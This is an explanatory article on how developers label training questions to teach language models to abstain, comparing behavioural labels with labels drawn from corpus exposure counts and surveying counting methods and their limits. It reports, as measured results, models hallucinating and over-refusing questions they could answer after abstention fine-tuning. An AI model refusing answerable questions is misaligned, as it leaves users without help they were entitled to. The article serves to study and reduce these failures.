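# Using evidence of training data exposure to decide when a language model should abstain

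## How models are taught to abstain, and the labels this needs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, the pretraining corpus, by adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). Almost all the facts the finished model can state come from this stage. During fine-tuning, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on a far smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with the replies they want.

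A language model assistant tends to answer even when it has no basis for an answer. Asked for the birthplace of an obscure poet, it may name a town as readily as it would name Stratford for Shakespeare. A fluent, false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination. The assistant could instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". Models guess partly because of how they are scored. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that guessing is always worthwhile under a scoring rule that treats mistakes and abstentions alike. Ordinary fine-tuning also encourages guessing, because every example in it ends with an answer.

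Abstention fine-tuning tries to teach a model to refuse questions it can't answer. A developer collects questions with reference answers and labels each one "answer" or "abstain". The label determines whether the target, the reply the model should learn to produce, is the correct answer or a refusal. Training then raises the probability of those targets, and developers hope the model will also refuse when it should on questions outside the training set. This depends on accurate labels, because training suppresses a good answer if a question the model could have answered is labeled "abstain", and rewards making one up if a question it can't answer is labeled "answer".

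### Labels from the model's own answers

The usual way to get labels is to test the model. A question's behavioural label is "answer" if the model answers it correctly, and "abstain" if it does not.

An early and much-copied version comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. The pretrained model answers each training question once. If its reply matches the reference, the question goes into a "certain" set, otherwise into an "uncertain" one. The training target keeps the correct answer in both cases and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A variant does the sorting without reference answers: the model replies ten times, and the method computes the entropy of the replies,

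u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the ten replies that gave answer a. Ten identical replies make u zero, and ten different ones make it ln 10, about 2.3. The most uncertain half of the questions get "unsure". The training had a large effect. On a set of questions with false premises, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model refused 97% after R-Tuning and 18% after ordinary fine-tuning.

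Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used a stricter test. They drew ten replies per question from Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. Earlier work had found that this crude check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. They set the threshold for counting a question as known at ten correct replies out of ten, and 45% of the test questions met it.

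After fine-tuning on these labels, the model gave a correct answer or rightly refused on 74.8% of the test questions, compared with 66.9% for an untuned model instructed to admit ignorance. But it now answered only 28.6% of all questions correctly, and it refused another 19.2% that its labels had marked as known. Such over-refusal is the standard side effect of the method. Training on pairs of better and worse replies brought correct answers back up to 39.3%.

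Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama on labels derived from other models' answers. Correct answers fell to 18.4% of all questions with labels from Mistral and to 8.9% with labels from Baichuan2. Both label sets contained many more refusals, which accounts for some of the drop, but a list of hard questions compiled for one model is clearly a poor guide to which questions are hard for another.

### Where behavioural labels fail

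The result of a behavioural test depends on the prompt's wording as well as on the model. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on 18,486 multiple-choice questions under several neutral instructions. Switching to a more concise instruction lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded the questions themselves, checked that the meaning had survived, and removed randomness from the models' replies. Overall accuracy usually changed by five points or less, but for some models up to 23% of questions switched between correct and incorrect. Models sometimes failed a question in its original wording but answered a paraphrase of it correctly.

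Those last cases require a distinction between stored and recallable facts. A fact is stored if some query or internal measurement can recover it from the model's weights. It is recallable if the model states it correctly and consistently when people ask in ordinary wordings, without looking anything up. A behavioural test with a single prompt can miss a stored fact, and it can also pass a fact that the model would fail to state if the question were reworded.

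How a model is invited to abstain also matters. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to true/false questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had much the same effect. When the option was removed, the models got about 66% of the questions they had declined to answer right. Guessing would get 50%, so if each question was either solved or guessed, the models had solved about a third of them. The questions were logic puzzles, and the effect nearly vanished on four-option exam questions, so it may not carry over to trivia.

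Other work also suggests that abstention depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an abstention prompt that suited GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the prompt required 80% confidence. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With the required confidence set at 100%, 13 of the 20 raised abstention above 80%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) adds that naming the abstention reply in a prompt can itself raise abstention, so a high rate of "I don't know" is weak evidence that a model is considering how likely it is to be right.

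Sampling also makes the labels noisy. If a question is labelled "answer" only when the model gets it right ten times out of ten, a question it gets right on 90% of tries has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of that label. It will probably be labelled "abstain", and two labelling runs would disagree about it some 45% of the time. Using a single try errs in the other direction, because a question the model gets right one time in four is still labelled "answer" a quarter of the time. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the mislabelling to lucky guesses and badly formatted replies. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate known from unknown questions, then discarded the three quarters of the data closest to its dividing line. For a Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, this raised a combined score for helpfulness and truthfulness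 from 74.4 under R-Tuning to 77.1, a small improvement for so much discarded data.

Then there is the threshold, which is a choice and can't be read off the model. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule that makes this plain. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one costs τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

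so it should answer only when p exceeds τ. What τ ought to be depends on how bad a mistake is. Ten out of ten is a cautious setting, and Cheng and colleagues found that raising the threshold produced more refusals and fewer correct answers. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, instead reward a model for expressing confidence when at least five of its ten replies agree in meaning. A question with seven correct, matching replies counts as safe ground under their rule and as unknown under the stricter one.

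Finally, behavioural labels become outdated during fine-tuning, because they describe the model as it was beforehand. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tuned a Llama 3 model only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, which should add no new facts. Even so, the probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the exam questions where that probability had been below one half. A higher probability doesn't always produce a correct answer, but the model does become able to answer some questions during training while their target is still "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues count this among the causes of over-refusal, along with the fact that near-identical questions often get opposite labels.

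Over-refusal can get much worse on questions from outside the training dataset. An and Xu applied R-Tuning to a Llama 3 model using one set of factual questions and then tested it on TriviaQA, where accuracy dropped from 68.4% to 26.3%.

### Labelling by exposure

The alternative is to base the labels on the model's training text. Exposure means whether, and how often, a fact appears in that text. An exposure label is "answer" if the training text contains the fact and "abstain" if it doesn't. Rewording a question or drawing more samples doesn't change the label, because the training text stays the same. Further training can change it only if it adds new facts.

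In 2023, Zhang and colleagues suggested comparing questions with the pretraining data, but left this for later because of the computation required. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) took up the idea in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, using Pythia, whose corpus is public, and trained models on the resulting labels. They argue that the behavioural rule of Cheng and colleagues treats inconsistency as ignorance, because they found that 94.7% of the questions it labels unanswerable had an answer in the corpus. But the proportion is the same across the whole test set they built, where 10,672 of 11,266 questions have a supporting document. The figure therefore mostly reflects how much trivia the corpus holds, and it doesn't establish that Pythia could have answered the questions it failed.

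Some developers use neither kind of label. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of open models, describes abstention data made from public documents. A pipeline writes factual questions from passages, checks the answers against those passages, and changes the target to "I don't know" wherever a question depends on its particular source or date. These labels depend on whether anyone could answer reliably from public information. If a fact is obscure but well documented, the target is still the answer, even if the model hasn't learned it.

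Three kinds of evidence can help show whether a model was exposed to a fact in training. Corpus counts come from searching the training text for passages that state the fact. Membership inference estimates from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data, so it could be used when the corpus is secret. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were given more or less weight in training, so they can suggest which documents contributed to an answer.

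### Exposed is one thing, recallable another

*PROOF* includes a question about where Solomon Mikhoels, a Soviet actor who ran a theatre in Moscow, was assassinated. The answer is Minsk. Four hypothetical models, each trained on its own corpus, might handle the question as follows.

| | Recallable | Not recallable |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed** | Many pages place the killing in Minsk, and the model answers "Minsk" in any wording. Both labels: answer. | One page places it in Minsk, and the model answers "Moscow". Exposure label: answer. Behavioural label: abstain. |
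| **Not exposed** | No page gives the place, yet the model answers "Minsk". Exposure label: abstain. Behavioural label: answer. | No page gives the place, and the model answers "Moscow". Both labels: abstain. |

The choice of label matters only where the two labels disagree. In the top right, training on the exposure label teaches the model to answer, although its answer is wrong. This helps if fine-tuning enables the model to recall the fact, but otherwise it teaches the model to guess a city. Which happens depends on how often exposure leads to learning, and models do fail to learn some facts in their training data.

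A model can land in the bottom left, with a correct answer about a fact labelled as unexposed, in several ways. It might infer the answer from related text, such as a statement that Mikhoels left for Minsk in January 1948 and died on the trip. It might guess. Or the corpus search might have missed a page in Russian, in which case the exposure label is wrong. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for abstention, gives some idea of the size of this group. GPT-OSS 120B, without search, scored 19.8% on questions built from pages newer than its published knowledge cut-off. Older pages may well have contained some of those facts, so it is unclear what share of its correct answers involved truly unexposed facts. Kusuma and colleagues leave this case out of their own four-way grid, where a question outside the corpus can end only in a proper refusal or a failure.

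### How to score a score

Exposure evidence is usually a number, and we have to judge how well it separates one kind of question from another. Suppose we have nine questions, each about one fact, and use the fact's corpus count to predict whether it is recallable. Four of the facts are recallable, with counts of 500, 60, 20 and 2. The other five are not, with counts of 30, 5, 1, 0 and 0.

If the model answers whenever the count is ten or more, it answers for three of the four recallable facts, a true positive rate of 75%, and for one of the other five, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the cut-off to one raises the true positive rate to 100%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 60%. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes how well the score performs without requiring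 a choice of cut-off.

The area is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Four positives and five negatives make 20 pairs. The facts with counts of 500 and 60 each score higher than all five negatives, the one with 20 scores higher than four, and the one with 2 scores higher than three. The positive case therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

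A rule with an AUROC of 0.85 can still be useless, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positives are. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found Qwen-3 32B correct about 4% of the time. If such a model were asked 1,000 questions and could recall the answers to 40, the cut-off of ten, with the error rates above, would let it answer 30 of those 40 and 192 of the other 960. So 192 of its 222 answers would be on facts it can't recall.

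## Counting how often a fact appears in the training data

The example of nine questions used corpus counts that were already given, but in practice someone has to produce them. Facts are hard to count because a fact connects a subject to an object through a relation, and writers can express that connection in many ways. Every workable method therefore counts something easier to find, such as a string of words or a pair of names. The resulting count includes some passages that don't state the fact and misses some that do.

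In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) explain their method with the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The subject is Dante, the relation is birthplace and the object is Florence. The same question works well for comparing the other methods.

### Exact strings

The most literal approach is to search for a sentence such as "Dante was born in Florence" and count the matches. Reading a trillion words afresh for every question would take far too long, so the search runs on an index called a suffix array. Suppose the whole corpus is eight words long:

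Dante was born in Florence Dante left Florence

Each word begins a suffix, meaning the stretch from that word to the end of the corpus. To build the array, a program sorts the eight suffixes alphabetically and records where each one starts, which gives 3, 6, 1, 8, 5, 4, 7, 2. The suffix "born in Florence…" comes first and starts at word 3, followed by "Dante left Florence" at word 6 and "Dante was born…" at word 1. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so the program can count "Dante" by finding the first and last entries that begin with it. There are two, and only one of them begins with "Dante was born". The program can search the sorted list by repeated halving, and finding a place among 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 halvings.

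In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such an index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Counting a string with it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the string is.

Fast search still misses paraphrases. A search for "Dante was born in Florence" misses "Florence, Dante's birthplace" and the Italian "Dante nacque a Firenze". In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched the RedPajama corpus for wording from NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. They found no match for 21% of the four-token sequences in the questions, or for 55% of the short key phrases that GPT-4o picked out from them. One of the unmatched phrases was "completion of tower of london", an event that a corpus this large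 presumably describes in other words.

A looser search only requires the important words to appear near each other. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) reduce the subject and object to their content words and count the places in Wikipedia where all of those words fall within a set distance. They ignore the relation between the subject and object. This finds "Florence, Dante's birthplace", but it also counts "Dante was exiled from Florence" and a line about a nurse called Florence who loves Dante.

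### Linked entities

An entity linker is a program that matches words and phrases in a text to entries in a catalogue of people, places and things. Ideally, it maps "Dante" and "Alighieri" to the same entry and distinguishes the city of Florence from Florence Nightingale.

Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker called DBpedia Spotlight over every document in several corpora and recorded which documents mention each entity. They then ran it on each question together with its accepted answers, which for the Dante question were "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". Their program takes the most common entity in the answers, Florence, and then the entity in the question that shares the most documents with it, Dante Alighieri. The researchers call the documents that mention both entities the question's relevant documents, and the number of these is the co-occurrence count.

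Many of the documents counted for a fact don't state it. Researchers read one matched document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the remaining 40% contained nothing relevant. A count of ten might therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact.

Errors in low counts are more serious for abstention. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero was probably a linking error. That is sensible when plotting a trend, but an exposure label becomes "abstain" exactly when the count is zero, so it depends on the value the method gets wrong most often. Small errors just above zero also matter, because overlooking one page turns a fact seen twice into a fact seen once, which would distort the monofact rate (the number of facts that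 appear exactly once, divided by the number of observations).

Counting in only one language also produces false zeros. The BLOOM models learned from text in many languages, but the linking covered only the English part of their corpus, so a sentence like "Dante nacque a Firenze" would not have been counted.

Linkers also tend to overlook indirect mentions. To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated all of English Wikipedia, marking 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. The annotations combine hyperlinks added by Wikipedia's editors, an entity linker, and a coreference program, which works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. In an article about the American footballer Josh Allen, the annotations distinguish "Buffalo" meaning his team from "Buffalo" meaning the city. The researchers also trained 12 small language models, with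 170 million to 1 billion parameters, on the annotated text.

To compare this index with string searches, Gottesman and colleagues retrieved passages about 1,000 entities and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each passage was about the entity. More than 97% of the passages from their index were, even when they retrieved many passages. Precision fell to 84% for a search on the entity's exact official name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases. Adding aliases mostly brought in wrong pages here, although it is the obvious way to find pages that a search on the official name misses.

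Even a perfect linker would not solve the problem that a model may recall a fact under one name but not another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions with only the subject's name changed. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It also named the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for his alias, "Pepillo II". The researchers counted how often each name appeared in the corpus and how often each entity appeared under any name. When questions used the standard name, the entity's total predicted accuracy better, and the count for the name itself added almost nothing. When questions used an alias, both counts usually helped predict accuracy.

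### Retrieval with a judging model

The remaining approach is to find likely passages and read them, much as a person would. A search program, or retriever, ranks passages by relevance to the question. A language model then reads the top few and decides whether each one states the answer. The model can accept "Florence, Dante's birthplace" and reject the sentence about exile. Kusuma and colleagues based their exposure labels on TIP-TriviaQA, a dataset that also relies on searching the corpus for supporting documents.

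The judge can only assess what the retriever finds, and retrievers often miss passages about obscure subjects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, compared several retrievers on PopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia entities, many of them little known. For the rarest entities, BM25, an older method that looks for shared words, placed a passage containing the answer among its top ten for 62.6% of questions. Four neural retrievers did so for between 52% and 55%, and one that the researchers trained for rare entities reached 74.5%. These figures overstate how often the retrievers found real evidence, since a passage can contain the word "Florence" without saying that the person in question was born there.

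A top-ten list also can't distinguish a fact that appears in ten documents from one that appears in ten thousand, so this method is better for checking whether a fact appears than for counting how often. The judge makes mistakes when a passage lacks context. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "his Mexico City Policy" without naming Donald Trump, whose name appears earlier in the document.

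The table shows how each method would treat five invented passages if all its parts worked as intended.

| Passage | Exact string | Both words nearby | Linked entities | Retrieval and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dante was born in Florence." | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted if retrieved |
| "Florence, birthplace of Alighieri" | Missed | Missed | Counted | Counted if retrieved |
| "Dante nacque a Firenze." | Missed | Missed | Missed by an English linker | Counted if both programs handle Italian |
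| "Dante was exiled from Florence." | Rejected | False hit | False hit | Rejected |
| "Florence, a nurse, loves Dante." | Rejected | False hit | Rejected | Rejected |

### Accuracy rises with the count

Co-occurrence counts are crude, but they track what models can recall. Kandpal and colleagues tested the BLOOM models (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and the GPT-Neo family (125 million to 20 billion). They gave each model four sample questions with answers, followed by a test question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, and counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. They then grouped the questions by number of relevant documents. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents for every model tested.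 It also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

Questions about rare facts may be harder in themselves, so the researchers measured how accurately human annotators answered Natural Questions. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result is stronger evidence against the questions being confusing than against the facts being hard to remember.

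Accuracy seems to depend more on how often the question's entity and the answer's entity appear together than on how famous either one is. The number of documents that mention either entity alone does correlate with accuracy, but neither count helps predict it among questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents. Gottesman and colleagues later found something similar in their 1-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy followed the number of shared passages more closely than it followed Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity.

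The strongest evidence in the study comes from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model was much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two differed little on questions that had only a few, because the first model could rarely answer those anyway.

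So the documents did contribute to the answers, and the trend isn't just a correlation. But the experiment was coarse. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and shortened the second model's training by the same proportion, so the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had removed. Deleting whole documents also removes everything else in them about Dante and Florence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the sentences that state the fact. Later retraining experiments control exposure more precisely.

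Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending this trend, they estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. But the trend depends on how BLOOM was trained as much as on its size. Fan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, with less than a twentieth as many parameters as the largest BLOOM model, answered 74.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, though they used different prompts and scoring.

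Rankings of TriviaQA questions by document count were very similar across five corpora, including the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. When a model's corpus is secret, counts from a public corpus can therefore give a rough idea of how common a piece of trivia is in it. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, scaling up counts from an open collection of web pages. This method helps much less with a fact that appears on one or two pages, because what matters then is whether the secret corpus included those particular pages.

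### From averages to single facts

Labelling requires a decision about each question, and the trend is far weaker for individual questions than the graph suggests. Each point Kandpal and colleagues plotted is an average over at least 500 questions, which hides the variation among them.

At BLOOM's approximate accuracy rates, a model would correctly answer 250 of 1,000 questions with ten relevant documents each, and 550 of 1,000 questions with 10,000 each. The high-count group would then contain 69% of the 800 correct answers and 37.5% of the 1,200 wrong ones. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the correct answer has the higher count in 43% of pairs and the same count in 45%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.66. Accuracy more than doubles between the groups, but the count is only modestly better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong one. Abstaining on every low-count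 question would discard 250 correct answers and leave 450 wrong ones in the high-count group.

The contrast was sharper when Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences from models' answers against Wikipedia. Only 24% of sentences were correct if their subject and object never appeared near each other, compared with 81% if they did so at least 20 times. If a rule treated every sentence in the second group as correct, it would still be wrong about one time in five. Fan and colleagues used the counts in further training instead, giving sentences a small reward or penalty according to the count, together with a larger signal for getting the final answer right. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and test. Noise in a reward can average out over many training updates, but an error in the exposure label for a single question does not.

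Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested whether corpus counts can flag individual hallucinations. They chose the RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the weights and the 1.3 trillion tokens of training text were public. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open from memory, and questions from CoQA with a passage to consult. For each question, the researchers looked up its sequences of one to five tokens in the corpus and averaged the counts. On the two sets answered from memory, the averages had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for detecting hallucinations. On CoQA, the averages had no measurable relationship with correctness.

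This weak result is more about the wording of the question than the fact. One of the study's examples begins "Published on Feb 21, 1848" and asks which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*. The sequence "on Feb 21" is common in RedPajama, but its count has nothing to do with Marx or Engels. The study therefore doesn't show how well co-occurrence counts would have done on the same questions.

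A better single predictor required no corpus at all. It was the average log-probability of the model's answer,

(1/n) Σ ln p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where y₁ to yₙ are the answer's tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one as it wrote. The closer the average is to zero, the more confident the model was.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested whether counts add anything to confidence by training small classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of one of these classifiers, a shallow decision tree, for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column adds the best count for the question, the best count for the answer, and the log-probability of the question.

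| Questions | Answer log-probability alone | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is fragile. A plain cut-off on log-probability, without a tree, scored 64.2%, and that figure varied by more than 12 points from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues replaced raw counts with scores from a simple count-based language model, the tree's accuracy fell to 55.2%, below the figure for log-probability alone. With the smaller RedPajama model and a more lenient definition of a correct answer, adding raw counts lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.1%. Some of the successes also had little to do with knowledge. On NQ-Open the model sometimes printed "Q:" instead of an answer, which a developer could catch with a one-line check. One branch of a tree used the counts to pick out a group of 57 wrong replies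 that included these.

Counting an entity under all its names also does little to predict whether a model will answer an individual question correctly. Nishida and colleagues measured the correlation between an entity's total count and accuracy, holding the count for the particular name fixed. Across ten models with public corpora, it was between 0.06 and 0.20, so the total count explained at most 4% of the remaining variation. The two counts overlap heavily, so this understates what they can predict together, but other factors must still explain a great deal.

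Guessing is one of those factors. According to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), countries that appear more often in OLMo 2's training corpus also tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the more familiar name, without having learned either country's area.

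How the text mentions a fact may also matter. Among facts with more than ten shared passages, those that LMEnt's 1-billion-parameter model recalled had a slightly larger share of passages that named both entities outright, rather than using words like "he" or "the team". The model also forgot some frequent facts after learning them. As training went on, it learned 8% of the rarest facts, those with one to ten shared passages in a given stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000.

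### The cut-off moves with model size

Any rule based on counts also needs a cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one model can be badly wrong for another. In *Predictable Confabulations*, the largest comparison of models, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "climate change" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated checker compared the 8,913 resulting references with library databases. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 that combined its accuracy and its relevance to the topic.

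For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the scores followed the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero to near one. In the fit, model size and topic frequency together account for 60% of the variation in quality across 384 pairs of model and topic (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points.

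S comes from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, rather than from a training corpus, because Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data of any model they tested. A topic with a million papers contains far more separate facts than a topic with a hundred, so a high S doesn't mean that any one reference appears often. The models also selected which references to give, and they probably gave the ones they recalled best. The formula describes how recall varies across topics, and each of its data points averages up to ten references, so it can't be used to predict whether a model will recall a particular paper that appeared ten times in its training data.

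It does show how steeply a cut-off could depend on size. Setting quality to one half and solving for S gives

log₁₀ S = (5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀ P) / 0.46.

A model with 405 billion parameters reaches that quality on topics with about 800 works, while one with 70 billion needs about 220,000. An 8-billion-parameter model would need some 240 million, far more than any topic in the study has. Small changes in the fitted coefficients would change these numbers a lot, so little can be trusted beyond the trend that larger models need fewer works. A separate measurement supports this trend by showing that the larger model could recall less famous work. Among the real papers that models named, the median had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version.

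Among small models, adding parameters may not improve recall of rare facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts with at least 100 shared passages but barely changed recall of facts with fewer.

Knowing a model's size isn't enough to set the cut-off, either. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 in Smith and colleagues' test, while Qwen3 8B, which has the same number of parameters, scored 0.05 with its reasoning mode off. A developer would have to choose a cut-off for each model by testing which facts it recalls at each count, and exposure labels were supposed to replace that kind of behavioural testing.

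### Open corpora and the cost of searching them

Exact counts are possible only for models whose training text is public. The main examples are these.

| Models | Public training text |
|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo | The Pile, about 380 billion tokens |
| BLOOM | ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes in many languages |
| RedPajama-INCITE | RedPajama, about 1.4 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo Mix 1124 and a smaller later mix, about 4 trillion tokens |
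| OLMo 3 | Three published training mixes |
| LMEnt | Annotated English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens |

Llama and Qwen don't qualify, because their developers released the weights but not the training corpus. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models don't qualify either, because outsiders don't have the weights or the corpus.

Recent models also learn in several stages, each with its own data, so a count from one stage can miss facts introduced in another. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) therefore adds up document counts from all three of OLMo 3's training data mixes. Nishida and colleagues instead tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at the end of its first stage, before the later data could affect the answers.

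Suffix arrays are the cheapest index to build. Liu and colleagues store seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for a position in the corpus, which comes to about 10 terabytes for RedPajama. One machine with 128 processors built the index in two days, and searches don't need the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models. Liu and colleagues also host a public search page for RedPajama, the Pile, C4 and the 3-trillion-token Dolma corpus, so researchers can get many counts for free.

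Entity linking takes more work. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to link 2.1 terabytes of text. LMEnt's fuller annotations took eight H100 GPUs five days, or 960 GPU-hours, for a corpus about 1,100 times smaller than OLMo 2's. If computation grew in proportion to corpus size, annotating OLMo 2's corpus would take more than a million GPU-hours. With a judging model, the computation depends instead on the number of questions. Checking ten passages for each of 10,000 questions takes 100,000 judgments, in addition to the computation needed to make the corpus searchable.

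Processing a sample of the corpus takes less computation than processing all of it. Nishida and colleagues linked a random 10% of OLMo 2's first-stage documents, which is plenty for studying average trends. But such a sample would miss a fact found in only one document nine times out of ten, and a fact found in ten documents about a third of the time. A developer who wants to label questions "abstain" because a fact's count is zero has to search the whole corpus.

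## Why seeing a fact and learning it are different things

Even if a developer knew exactly how often a training corpus states each fact, using those counts to label questions "answer" or "abstain" would still require assuming that the model knows the facts in the corpus and can't know any others. Both assumptions can be wrong, because the counts describe only the training text, not what the weights store or what the model can recall.

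In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the page's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about what came next. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's replies to either task were correct. To count as recallable, it had to pass the same threshold on four questions asked without the page, two about the fact's object and two about its subject.

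GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Small models had stored far fewer. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed the storage test on 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed it on 23%. Calderon and colleagues couldn't check whether the models had seen the facts in training, because most of the models' corpora are secret, but developers almost always train on Wikipedia.

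### Correct answers without a matching passage

Models sometimes answer correctly even when a search of their corpus finds nothing. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and tested them on BEAR, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts. For each fact, they counted the sentences that name both its subject and its object. They then fitted a curve to the results:

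probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of matching sentences, and α describes how efficiently a model learns from them. The values of α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. When x is zero, the formula gives 12% regardless of α.

Christoph and colleagues suggest that their search missed some sentences, and that the models made educated guesses from related facts. Some correct answers on a multiple-choice test also come from luck. The 12% figure is therefore an upper limit on how often these models knew a fact that Wikipedia truly lacked, and the true rate could be much lower.

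Guessing works best when one answer is common, as "Moscow" probably is for the places where Soviet actors died. Models can only occasionally work out a fact they haven't stored by reasoning from related facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning models recovered at most 20% of the facts that failed the storage test, compared with 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Without reasoning, fewer than 0.5% of facts were recallable but not stored. A lucky guess is rarely right on all four questions, so this strict test excludes many answers that an ordinary quiz would count as correct.

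### Removing facts from the training text

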